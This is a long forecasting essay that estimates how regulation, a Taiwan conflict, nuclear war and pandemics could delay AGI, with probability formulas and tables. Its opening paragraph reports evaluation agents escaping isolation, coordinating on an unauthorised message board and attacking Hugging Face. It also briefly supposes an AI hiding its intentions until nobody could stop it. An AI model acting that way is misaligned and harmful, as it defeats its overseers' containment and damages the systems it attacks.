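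In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack was an early test of how governments respond to an AI incident. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal, but he gave the incident as one of his two reasons for proposing a slowdown. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the internet.

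The political response was weak. The accord followed in September, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Neither step limits how fast a company may improve its models. The government's most forceful action of the year, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, came before the break-in and without any disaster. So officials may act more readily on a specific fear about cyberattacks than on an incident that is hard to explain and has no obvious victims.

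A worse incident could change this. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, advises people who want a pause to lobby the federal government if an incident about ten times as severe happens within six months, and otherwise to focus on the companies and California. Alexander defines a "warning shot" as an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the arrival of COVID, and gives a 50% chance of one before the point of no return. Such an event might also come after AGI, and an AI able to cause great harm might be able to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

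A forecaster can combine these judgments with one formula:

chance of a year's delay = P(disaster) × P(strong rules if disaster) + P(no disaster) × P(strong rules if no disaster)

The next table assumes a 5% chance of such rules without a disaster, an illustrative figure that reflects the present politics.

| Chance of a disaster before AGI | 25% chance that it brings strong rules | 50% chance that it brings strong rules |
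|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 40% | 13% | 23% |
| 60% | 17% | 32% |

The panel's 19% fits, for example, a 40% chance of a disaster, a 40% chance that governments then respond strongly enough to delay AGI by a year, and a 5% chance of such a delay without a disaster. But a disaster becomes more likely the longer AGI takes. At 10% a year, its probability is 19% over two years and 57% over eight. If the other two figures stay the same, the probability of a year's delay is about 12% if AGI would otherwise arrive in two years and 25% if it would arrive in eight. Using the panel's 19% in both cases overstates the effect of regulation on early dates and understates it for dates near 2036, which matter most to a ten-year forecast.

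## Estimating the delay from war, nuclear war and pandemics

Wars and pandemics can delay AGI even if nobody wants to slow the research. The AI Futures Project's dates don't include these risks, so anyone who starts from those dates has to account for the risks separately. Hardly anyone has studied how a war or a pandemic would change the date of AGI, so most of the delays in this table are inferences from what AI companies need to keep operating. The estimates are for a case in which TED-AI would otherwise be several years away.

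| Event | Chance within ten years | Main inputs lost | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict that stops Taiwan's chip exports for years | 10–35% | New chips, investment | About 1–5 years |
| Nuclear attack short of a full exchange | 5–10% | Investment, plus chips or memory if the war is in East Asia | Months, or up to 5 years in East Asia |
| Full nuclear exchange | 0.5–1% | Almost everything | Decades |
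| Pandemic about as severe as COVID-19 | About 18% | Some supplies | Less than 6 months |
| Pandemic that kills over a tenth of humanity | 0.1–1% | Staff, chips, electricity, investment | 1–10 years or more |

### How much AI depends on Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the advanced AI chips that Nvidia, Google and others design, mostly in Taiwan. In 2019, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. Its share has probably fallen since TSMC opened a plant in Arizona, but some chips made there have been sent to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

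*TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC added $100 billion in July to an earlier US commitment of $165 billion, which brings its plans for Arizona to 12 chip plants and a research centre. President Trump has said the United States could capture half of the world chip market. Taiwan's economy minister disagrees and predicts that TSMC will keep more capacity in Taiwan than in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reports that the company also plans 16 plants in Taiwan.

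TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. If later plants take as long, those it starts in 2027 will open in 2031 or 2032. A war before 2030 would therefore cut off most of the supply of AI chips, but one in 2035 might cut off much less.

### The chance of a blockade or invasion

Published estimates differ widely, even for the same event. In November 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 10% chance that China would launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by 2028 (casens, 2022, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*). Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a blog post, reports the Manifold prices, but its author thought 22% a bit high and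 bet against it.

Forecasters think a blockade is more likely than an invasion. On a related Metaculus question, 90 people gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 and 70% before 2035. Semafor's *Fears of global war grow among security experts* reports that 65% of the strategy experts surveyed by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agreed at least somewhat that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% a year earlier. The 65% shouldn't be used in a forecast as the probability of an attack, because it is the share of experts who agreed, and an expert could agree while thinking an attack only slightly more likely than not.

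More recent evidence suggests a lower risk for the next year or so. American officials told Reuters in October 2026 that an invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely (*US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, The Straits Times, 2026). Their main reasons were that an anti-corruption campaign has set back the Chinese military's preparations and that Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. One official said an invasion would be the most difficult military operation since the Normandy landings.

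The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2026) also thinks an attack is unlikely while only two men run China's military commission. But it considers a more worrying explanation for the purge, that President Xi dismissed his top general because he thought an immediate attack was infeasible. The general preferred to be ready by 2035, which is still within the ten-year period.

The officials expect the danger to grow from 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that the party gained ground in local elections in late November 2026 but failed to unseat its main rival's incumbents in key cities. Local results are a weak guide to the presidency, since the DPP did badly in the local elections of 2022 and still won the presidential election 14 months later.

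History gives a lower estimate than the prediction markets. China has threatened Taiwan since 1949 without invading it. After 77 years without an invasion, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 10 ÷ 88, or about 11%, for the next ten years. That is probably too low, because China's military is far stronger than it was for most of that time. The blockade forecasts probably overstate the risk of a lasting chip shortage, because a blockade could end within weeks. Most reasonable estimates of the chance of a conflict that stops chip exports for years fall between 10% and 35%, and 20% is a fair central figure.

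### What a halt in deliveries would cost

If exports stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep running, so AI companies would lose only the growth in computing power they had expected. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power when a war begins and would normally have 900 two years later. With no new chips, it would still have about 100, since few would break. If algorithms kept improving 6-fold a year, researchers could by then do 36 times as much with those 100 units.

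In the earlier calculation, a three-year stoppage in hardware growth delayed AGI by 38% to 66% of the stoppage's length, depending on how heavily algorithmic research relies on new chips. The table below applies those percentages to two-year and five-year stoppages. It also includes a more pessimistic model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

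| Length of outage | Algorithms don't depend on new chips | Compute supplies 45% of research growth | Algorithms depend entirely on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | Nearly 2 years |
| Five years | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | Nearly 5 years |

If AGI would otherwise arrive in mid-2034, a five-year outage that began in 2029 would move it to between spring 2036 and 2039.

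Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, and therefore computing power, are the only limit on better algorithms. On that assumption, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, and if computing power stops growing, the horizon soon nearly stops growing too. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms hardly differ. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute but levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

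The model leaves out AI that does AI research, and events in 2026 fit it poorly. Time horizons used to double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. The horizon now doubles every 3.6months, or grows about tenfold a year. For strict proportionality to hold, research compute would have to be growing about tenfold a year too, while the world's stock of AI chips grows only 3.3-fold. A company could manage that for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research. But AI labour is a more likely explanation for at least part of the change, so the last column is best read as an upper limit.

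The timing of a war can matter more than the length of the outage. In one run of the AI Futures Model, with older settings that put the Automated Coder in 2030, permanently stopping growth in computing power at the start of 2027 delayed that milestone to 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delayed it only to March 2031, because the simulated company already had almost enough chips. A forecaster who expects AGI before 2030 should therefore expect a much shorter delay from a war in 2029 than one who expects AGI in 2035.

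The table also assumes that no new chips arrive from anywhere. If plants outside Taiwan could supply 30% of earlier deliveries, the world's stock would still grow by about a third in the first year. A two-year outage would then delay AGI by about 7 to 12 months, instead of 9 to 16.

### How long replacement would take

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report estimating that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion with a much gloomier forecast, that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

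Twenty months may be long enough for a competitor to match TSMC's technology, but matching its output would take longer. Nvidia would have to buy capacity from Samsung or Intel, adapt its designs to their plants, make new masks (the stencils that print the circuits) and wait for the plants to reduce the share of faulty chips. Apple and TSMC's other customers would want the same capacity, so chipmakers would also have to build new plants. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took four and a half years in peacetime, with help from engineers in Taiwan. Two to five years is therefore a reasonable range for the outage, though output would recover gradually during that time.

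Capturing the plants would probably not help China much. Fighting could easily wreck them, and much of TSMC's advantage is the knowledge of its engineers, who might refuse to work for an occupier. American companies own most of the AI chips now running, so an American company would probably still build the first TED-AI, but later.

A blockade could do less harm. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores about two weeks' supply of natural gas, so power cuts might stop the chip plants without damaging them. If ships returned after three months and the plants restarted promptly, the formula gives a delay of only five to nine weeks. The two sides might also agree to terms that give Chinese companies better access to chips, and AI research outside Taiwan would hardly slow.

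A full war would also harm investment. Bloomberg Economics estimates that American GDP would fall by 6.6% in the first year, China's by 11% and South Korea's by 23% (Insurance Journal, 2026). American GDP fell by about 2.6% in 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis. Such a slump would leave AI companies short of money for researchers just as new chips stopped arriving, and the delay could then last as long as the interruption in chip supply.

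### The probability of nuclear war

To convert an annual risk p into a ten-year risk, a forecaster calculates the chance of ten safe years in a row and subtracts it from one:

ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A reasonable estimate for the chance of any nuclear attack, large or small, over ten years is 5–10%, which corresponds to an annual risk of about 0.5–1%. The historical record is too short to show which end of that range is more accurate. Nobody has attacked with a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since Nagasaki. The chance of going that long without an attack would be 67% at an annual risk of 0.5% and 44% at 1%. At 3% it would be only 8%, so a risk that high looks unlikely unless the world has become more dangerous.

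Many strategists are more pessimistic. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2033*, 31% of respondents expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years and 58% didn't. Those who expected it mostly envisaged a regional conflict and considered Russia the most likely attacker. In the council's latest survey, *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 40% foresaw another world war within ten years. Like the Taiwan figures, these percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities.

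The Forecasting Research Institute has asked for probabilities of much larger nuclear wars. In its 2022 tournament, it asked about a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), it asked about a war that kills more than 10 million people by 2045. The last column of the table shows each estimate spread evenly over the years it covers.

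| Event and group | Published median | Equivalent ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million deaths by 2045, nuclear experts | 5% | 2.4% |
| Over 10 million deaths by 2045, superforecasters | 1% | 0.5% |
| Over a tenth of humanity by 2100, experts | 8% | 1.1% |
| Over a tenth of humanity by 2100, superforecasters | 4% | 0.5% |

The estimates from both groups of superforecasters come to 0.5%, although one event would kill about 80 times as many people as the other. Perhaps the 2022 group expected the risk to rise later in the century. People also find it hard to distinguish between probabilities this small. Superforecasters deserve a good deal of weight on geopolitics, but nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars. The chance of a full nuclear exchange between great powers is therefore perhaps 0.5–1% over ten years, roughly a tenth of the chance of any nuclear attack.

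### A limited exchange

Nobody appears to have published a study of how a nuclear war would change the date of AGI. The effects of a limited exchange would depend mainly on where it happened. One or two weapons used on a battlefield in Europe would frighten investors and might cause a recession, but the chip plants, data centres and research teams would survive. Such an exchange seems likely to delay AGI by some months.

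A nuclear exchange in Korea or around Taiwan would be much worse for AI. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs, so a war there could stop deliveries even if TSMC's plants were undamaged. In that case, the five-year row of the outage table is a better guide to the delay, though investors' alarm would add to it.

Cities can recover quickly from a nuclear attack if the rest of the country still works. Trams ran again in part of Hiroshima within three days of the bomb. Recovery there depended on help from undamaged places, as a chip industry's recovery would. Samsung could rebuild a plant in Texas with Dutch and Japanese machines if the Netherlands and Japan were still exporting them.

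Even a regional nuclear war might reduce food supplies worldwide. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled how soot from burning cities would block sunlight. In the smallest India-Pakistan war they modelled, global calorie production fell by 7% within five years. Other researchers, including a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expect far less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. A 7% loss would be a disaster for poor countries, but rich countries could still feed their AI engineers, so it would add little to the delay in AGI.

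### A full exchange

A war between the United States and Russia or China would destroy several things that AI research needs, and the loss of each would make the others harder to restore. Nuclear explosions high above a country produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids. An American test in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Replacing large transformers takes years even when all the factories that make them are working. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, is next to Washington, and many leading AI researchers live around San Francisco.

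Chip production would be especially hard to revive. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, assembles the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and each machine has about 100,000 parts. A country that escaped attack would have to recreate much of that supply chain without the people who understand it.

Survivors would need food and money before they could do any of this. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, calorie production fell by about 90% three to four years after the fighting. Even if the true figure were half that, governments would put surviving fuel, electricity and workers into farming. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, wrote in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) that survivors would have to restart production before they used up the stocks that the attack had spared. If they failed, the economy would keep shrinking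 and many more people would die. An economy in that state would have no savings to invest in AI.

Data centres in countries that were not attacked might still hold copies of existing models, and their staff could keep improving them while the power lasted. If AGI were only months away when the war began, they might conceivably finish it. In nearly every other case, the delay would last decades. A more exact figure would not change a ten-year forecast, because delays of 15 and 50 years both put AGI beyond 2036.

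### Pandemics

COVID-19 gives some direct evidence. Factories closed, ports jammed, and carmakers built millions fewer vehicles in 2021 because they couldn't get chips. But AI research continued, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues collected for 2018 to 2025, both OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew roughly exponentially, with no visible break during the pandemic. However, there are few models from those years and the compute figures involve some guesswork, so a delay of a few months could easily go unnoticed.

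Several circumstances helped AI development during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers could work from home, and a data centre needs few people on site. Taiwan kept the virus almost entirely out in 2020, so its chip plants stayed open. Lockdowns also increased demand for online services, which gave the companies selling them more money to invest. The chip shortage hurt carmakers partly because they had cancelled orders and electronics companies had taken the production capacity.

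Marani, Katul and colleagues studied four centuries of outbreaks in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021) and put the chance of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 at about 2% a year, or 18% over ten years. A similar pandemic now might disrupt AI development a little more than COVID-19 did, since AI companies need far more new hardware than they did in 2020. But AI also does more of the research, so less of it depends on people staying healthy. A delay of zero to six months is a reasonable estimate.

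A pathogen designed to spread and kill could be much worse. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.8%. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, those estimates come to about 0.4% and 0.1% per decade.

AI may have raised the risk since then. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Over ten years, these are risks of 3% and 14%. The experts also thought strong safeguards could bring the annual risk back to about 0.4%. Most such epidemics would be far too small to slow AI, but the fivefold increase is a reason to allow up to 1% for the extreme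 case.

If a disease killed a tenth of the people who caught it, including the young, essential workers might refuse to leave home. Chip plants can't run without technicians, and power stations can't run for long without operators and fuel deliveries. Closing only the chip plants for a year would delay AGI by about five to eight months, according to the earlier formula. If electricity failed too, or governments fell, the delay could be several years or more, though no study supports a precise figure. The shortage of workers would make AI more valuable, however, and countries that controlled the disease early would have a strong reason to invest in AI.

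### Whether war could speed AGI up

The Second World War is the usual example of a war that sped up a technology. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. It paid for several unproven ways of making bomb fuel at once, which hardly any government would have done in peacetime. The war also led Britain to build Colossus, an electronic computer that helped break German codes from early 1944, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, a faster and more flexible machine.

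These examples are less encouraging than they seem. ENIAC's builders finished it only after the war ended. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so other engineers could learn little from it. The German government refused to fund an electronic computer that Konrad Zuse's team proposed, because officials expected to win the war before it was ready. A government that expects a short war tends to cut projects that won't help in time, and it may decide AGI is one of them.

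More public funding would achieve less for AI than it did for the atomic bomb, because the bomb project lacked money and AI companies already have a great deal of it. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and annual spending on AI data centres is more than twenty times that. Extra funding would help even less if a war over Taiwan had left few chips to buy.

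A government could do more by changing who gets the existing chips. Suppose the leading company has 15% of the world's AI computing power, and the US government seizes other companies' chips to raise that share to 60%. The company's computing power would immediately quadruple, which is equivalent to about 1.3 years of hardware growth at 3-fold a year. This would recover nearly two-thirds of the growth lost in a two-year outage. Officials could also exempt power plants from environmental rules and make rival companies share their algorithms. But the military would want chips for weapons and intelligence, and secrecy would slow the exchange of ideas.

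The prediction market question *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* asks whether military research or chip losses would have the larger effect. One commenter argues that the war would probably be too short for military research to have the larger effect, but that the prospect of war is already speeding up work on drones. However, better drones don't bring AGI much closer, and the engineers who build them aren't working on general systems. Acceleration seems most likely in a long cold war, or in a hot war that leaves the chip plants intact, if leaders come to see AGI as the decisive weapon. In a war over Taiwan, the loss of chips would probably outweigh any state support.

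### Whether approaching AGI makes war more likely

A country that expects its rival to build AGI first may decide that it is safer to act before that happens. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that Beijing could look for ways to hold American companies back if Chinese leaders concluded that the United States was close to a breakthrough and that their own efforts were too slow. This could begin with cyberattacks or sabotage and escalate from there. It is debatable whether President Xi believes that AGI is imminent.

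Present fears of war over Taiwan have causes other than AI. The officials who spoke to Reuters explained the timing by elections and military readiness, and the account of their reasoning doesn't mention AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters often assume a conflict between the two countries would be about AI, when there is a decent chance that war comes first, for older reasons. Chinese companies also need the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan, which may even restrain Beijing for now.

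Agreements to slow AI could themselves be dangerous. Plan A relies on each side threatening to destroy the other's chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that waiting days to strike could be fatal, because a country that broke the deal might improve its AI very quickly and use it to defend its data centres. The proposed remedy is for each country to keep its armed forces well away from its data centres. Such a plan might deter cheating, but it would give leaders very little time to find out whether an alarm was false.

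If rivalry over AGI raises the risk of war, it will do so mostly in the last year or two before AGI, when the other side can see that it is close. At that stage, attacks on data centres would matter more than they would earlier, and a loss of new chips would matter less. Suppose AGI is one year away at the normal pace and algorithms keep improving 6-fold a year. A halt in chip deliveries alone would then cause the seven-month delay calculated earlier. If attacks also destroy 90% of the leading company's existing chips, and it can't borrow others, better algorithms have to make up a 180-fold gap instead of an 18-fold one. That takes 2.9 years instead of one, a delay of almost two years.

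## Combining the estimates into one ten-year probability

A forecaster can combine a no-slowdown forecast with a list of possible disruptions by estimating the chance of AGI in each case, including the case with no disruption. The ten-year probability is the sum of these estimates, each weighted by how likely its case is. This is more accurate than the simplest method, which multiplies together the chances that each thing goes well. Multiplying works only if any single failure would push AGI past the deadline, and many failures would delay it by much less.

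### Ten factors that multiply to 0.4%

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published the fullest attempt to multiply conditional probabilities into one estimate. They estimated the chance that AI, with robots where necessary, will do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less by 2043. They listed ten things that must happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| What must happen by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
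|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% | 0.67% |
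| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Without the last five factors, which multiply to 38%, the answer would still be only 1.1%.

An event counts as a derailment only if it delays transformative AGI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years. Their 95% chance of avoiding derailment by depression implies that about half of such depressions would cause a long enough delay. One critic thought the share was closer to one in ten, having found no sign that past financial crises had slowed patents, research papers or the growth of AI models. That would raise the 95% to 99%.

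They expected that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would come near the end of the period, when even a short delay could make it miss the deadline. They advised readers who expect it within five to ten years to use lower derailment risks. One of them conceded that their estimate for a war over Taiwan might be too high, because they had relied too much on where companies make chips today.

### Objections and replies

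Multiplying many stages can give absurdly low answers, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 Nate Silver multiplied six stages at 50% each to give Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. But a few famous failures don't prove that the method usually fails. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are general enough to cover any likely route to transformative AGI. They also applied the framework to 2100 and got 41%, so multiplying ten figures doesn't have to produce a tiny answer.

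Several critics objected that the steps are correlated, since whatever makes AI cheap to run probably also helps companies build chips and power stations. Correlation alone doesn't invalidate the product, because the chance of A and B is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they followed this rule, and that their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. But it is hard to fully imagine a world in which those steps have succeeded. If AI already did a fifth of all work, for instance, a severe depression might be much less likely than in the past.

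The objection that success in one step can make up for weakness in another is harder to answer. Suppose five independent quantities are each equally likely to be above or below average, and a project succeeds if their sum is above average. Its chance of success is 50%, but a forecaster who required all five to be above average would estimate one in 32, or about 3%. AI partly resembles the sum, because better algorithms need fewer chips and a better controller can compensate for a clumsier robot.

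Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they averaged over a wide range of possible computing requirements, which deals with part of the problem. But they define the first step as finding algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. The next two steps concern learning time and running costs, so they may have counted some of the same doubts twice when multiplying the probabilities.

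The list also includes five events that could throw progress off course but none that could put it back. A critic suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that makes the missing discoveries, and an economic boom that greatly increases spending on AI. If each had a 5% chance of putting AI back on course, the overall estimate would rise from 0.4% to more than 14%. At 1% each, it would still be about 3%. The authors called the criticism reasonable and agreed that they hadn't explicitly allowed for such scenarios. The critic's percentages were guesses, and a boom might not be enough if the technology were decades away. But an estimate of 0.4% requires being more than 99% sure that no unexpected route exists.

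The definition is extreme, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they would give higher probabilities to AI as smart as people, or to AI that more than doubles the world's GDP. TED-AI has no price limit and needs no robots, so their third, fourth and fifth steps mostly don't apply. Multiplying their first two figures, 60% × 40%, gives roughly a 24% chance by 2043 before any derailment, more than twenty times the figure for transformative AGI. The chance could be lower, because a company must still be able to afford to run the system, or higher, because the 40% allows for slow learning in physical jobs.

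### The technical factors since 2023

The 60% for algorithms now looks too low. In late 2023 Anthropic's models could complete only two-minute tasks with 50% reliability, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Three years later the best public models reached 27-hour tasks, though on a different set of tasks. Their weak judgment and inability to learn on the job still leave room for doubt.

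Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected AI to speed up AI research only modestly before it became very capable. They reasoned that automating half the work at a company of 400 people would let it do the work of 800, and they didn't consider that a dramatic change. They thought they probably disagreed with their critics most about the rate of self-improvement. There are still 17 years before 2043, and if METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled, the gain in researchers' labour is probably already much larger than twofold.

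The evidence on learning speed is mixed. The 40% reflects a concern that AI would have to learn many jobs from slow and expensive experience in the real world. If someone invented the algorithms in 2038, only about five years would remain for that learning. The paper's main example was self-driving cars, which were learning more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but it began as a Google project in 2009. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt immediately, AI has learned much faster than most people expected.

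Later events have weakened the 16% for running costs the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that it takes about a million computer operations to reproduce one firing of a synapse, a connection between brain cells. A whole brain would then perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which on this assumption is no more than one brain performs in twelve days. A million operations per firing therefore looks like a poor guide to what AI needs, although the models can't do everything a person can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed that AI might be far more efficient than the brain, and said that lowering their figure for operations per firing ten- to a hundredfold would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

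Chips and power are harder to judge. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that American cloud companies would spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2024. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, the world's stock of AI chips is now about 65 times as large as when the paper appeared. But electrical transformers and turbines remain scarce, and growth at that rate can't continue until 2043.

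The robot step has changed least. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that many people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies rarely hired them. Human operators already have general intelligence, so the robots' bodies must have been a large part of the problem, and better AI models alone won't fix that.

Suppose a reader raised the five technical factors to an illustrative 80%, 70%, 50%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to 10%. With the original derailment factors, the total would be just under 4%, ten times the published estimate. However, this calculation applies the same derailment risk to AGI due in 2032 as to AGI due in 2042.

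### Adding up the scenarios

A delay matters only if it pushes AGI past the deadline, so the following rule takes account of the time to spare:

P(AGI by deadline) = Σ P(scenario) × P₀(AGI by deadline − delay)

P₀ is the no-slowdown probability, and Σ means that the forecaster adds the results for all scenarios, including the one in which nothing disrupts the research. The scenarios must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%.

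In an illustrative fast forecast, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 65% by the end of 2033 and 75% by the end of 2036 if nothing slows it down. Suppose there is a 75% chance of no delay, a 20% chance of a three-year delay and a 5% chance of an eight-year delay. With a three-year delay, AGI arrives by the end of 2036 only if it would otherwise have arrived by the end of 2033. The next table applies the rule to this forecast and to a slow one with chances of 5%, 20% and 30% by the same dates.

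| Scenario | Chance of scenario | AGI must otherwise arrive by the end of | Fast forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 75% | 2036 | 75% × 75% = 56.25% | 75% × 30% = 22.5% |
| Three-year delay | 20% | 2033 | 20% × 65% = 13% | 20% × 20% = 4% |
| Eight-year delay | 5% | 2028 | 5% × 30% = 1.5% | 5% × 5% = 0.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 71% | 27% |

Simply multiplying the probabilities would have been correct only if every disruption prevented AGI within the ten years. For the fast forecast, it would have given 75% × 75%, or 56%, which is 15 points too low.

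Disruption lowers the fast forecast by about four percentage points and the slow one by about three. The slow forecast loses a larger share of its original probability, 11% compared with 6%, because the slow forecaster places a third of the ten-year probability in the last three years, when even a moderate delay would push AGI past the deadline, while the fast forecaster places less than a seventh there.

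Short delays hardly change either result. In both forecasts, the chance of AGI rises by 10 points between the end of 2033 and the end of 2036, or about 3.3 points a year, so a six-month delay would lower it by less than two points even if the delay were certain to happen. An eight-year delay, if it were certain, would lower the fast forecast by 45 points and the slow one by 25. In the fast forecast, the 5% chance of an eight-year delay lowers the probability of AGI slightly more than the 20% chance of a three-year delay.

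Short delays matter much more to forecasts with earlier deadlines. Oscar used a version of this rule to combine the AI Futures Project's dates with the Swift Centre panel's delays, which average about eight months. For each of the project's forecasters, Oscar adjusted the model's range of TED-AI dates to fit the November update and added a delay drawn from the panel's forecast. In Oscar's example, someone's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2028 falls from about 80% to 60% after allowing for deliberate pacing. An eight-month delay would lower the fast forecast for the end of 2036 by only about two percentage points.

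### Where the sum goes wrong

A war in 2034 can't delay an AGI built in 2030, so using the full ten-year risk for every case overstates the effect of disruption. Suppose the disruptions in the example are equally likely to begin at any time in the ten years. If AGI is due in mid-2031, less than half of the ten-year risk falls before then. Counting only disruptions that begin before AGI is due raises the fast result from 71% to about 72% and the slow one from 27% to about 28%.

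Fast progress can also make a slowdown more likely. Amodei would have had less reason to call for one in September 2026 if AI had been improving slowly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimates of the risks of regulation and war for a world on course for AGI. They also assumed that such a world would face a higher risk of engineered pandemics and a lower risk of natural ones. But fast progress also leaves governments less time to act.

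A forecaster who believes in either effect should use different disruption probabilities for early and late arrival dates, though this may not change the ten-year result much. The fast forecast gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and no delay of eight years or less could move those cases past 2036, so doubling the chance of a three-year delay would not affect them. Doubling it for cases due between 2034 and 2036 would lower the ten-year probability by two percentage points. A very long delay could affect the early cases too. If alarm at fast progress led to a treaty that blocked AGI until after 2036 in a tenth of them, the ten-year probability would fall by three points.

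Separate disruptions may share a cause. A war over Taiwan would probably bring a deep recession, and a forecaster who lists the two as independent events may count that recession twice. Delays can also overlap in time. If a three-year chip shortage happened during a three-year ban on training, the total delay would be much closer to three years than to six.

The rule also works only if the starting forecast assumes no slowdown. LEAP's implied 16% already includes some risk of disruption, so cutting it by another 11%, as in the slow example, would give 14% and count that risk twice.

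The rule can also include acceleration, which most forecasts leave out. If a government project brought AGI forward by two years, the forecaster would use the no-slowdown chance for the end of 2038 in that scenario. If the slow forecast gives 36% by then, moving 10% of the probability from the no-delay scenario to this one would add only 0.6 points. Acceleration could change Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate much more because it starts at 0.4% rather than 27%, so a few extra points would multiply it many times.

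### A checklist for other people's forecasts

These questions help a reader judge a published forecast and compare it with others.

1. What must the AI be able to do, at what price, and must anyone be selling or using it?
2. Is the date a mode or a median, and what chance does the forecaster give for the end of 2036?
3. Which disruptions does the forecast already include? If the forecaster doesn't say, the wording of the original question may help.
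4. Which input to the no-slowdown estimate is the most doubtful, and how far does the date move if that input is wrong by a factor of two?
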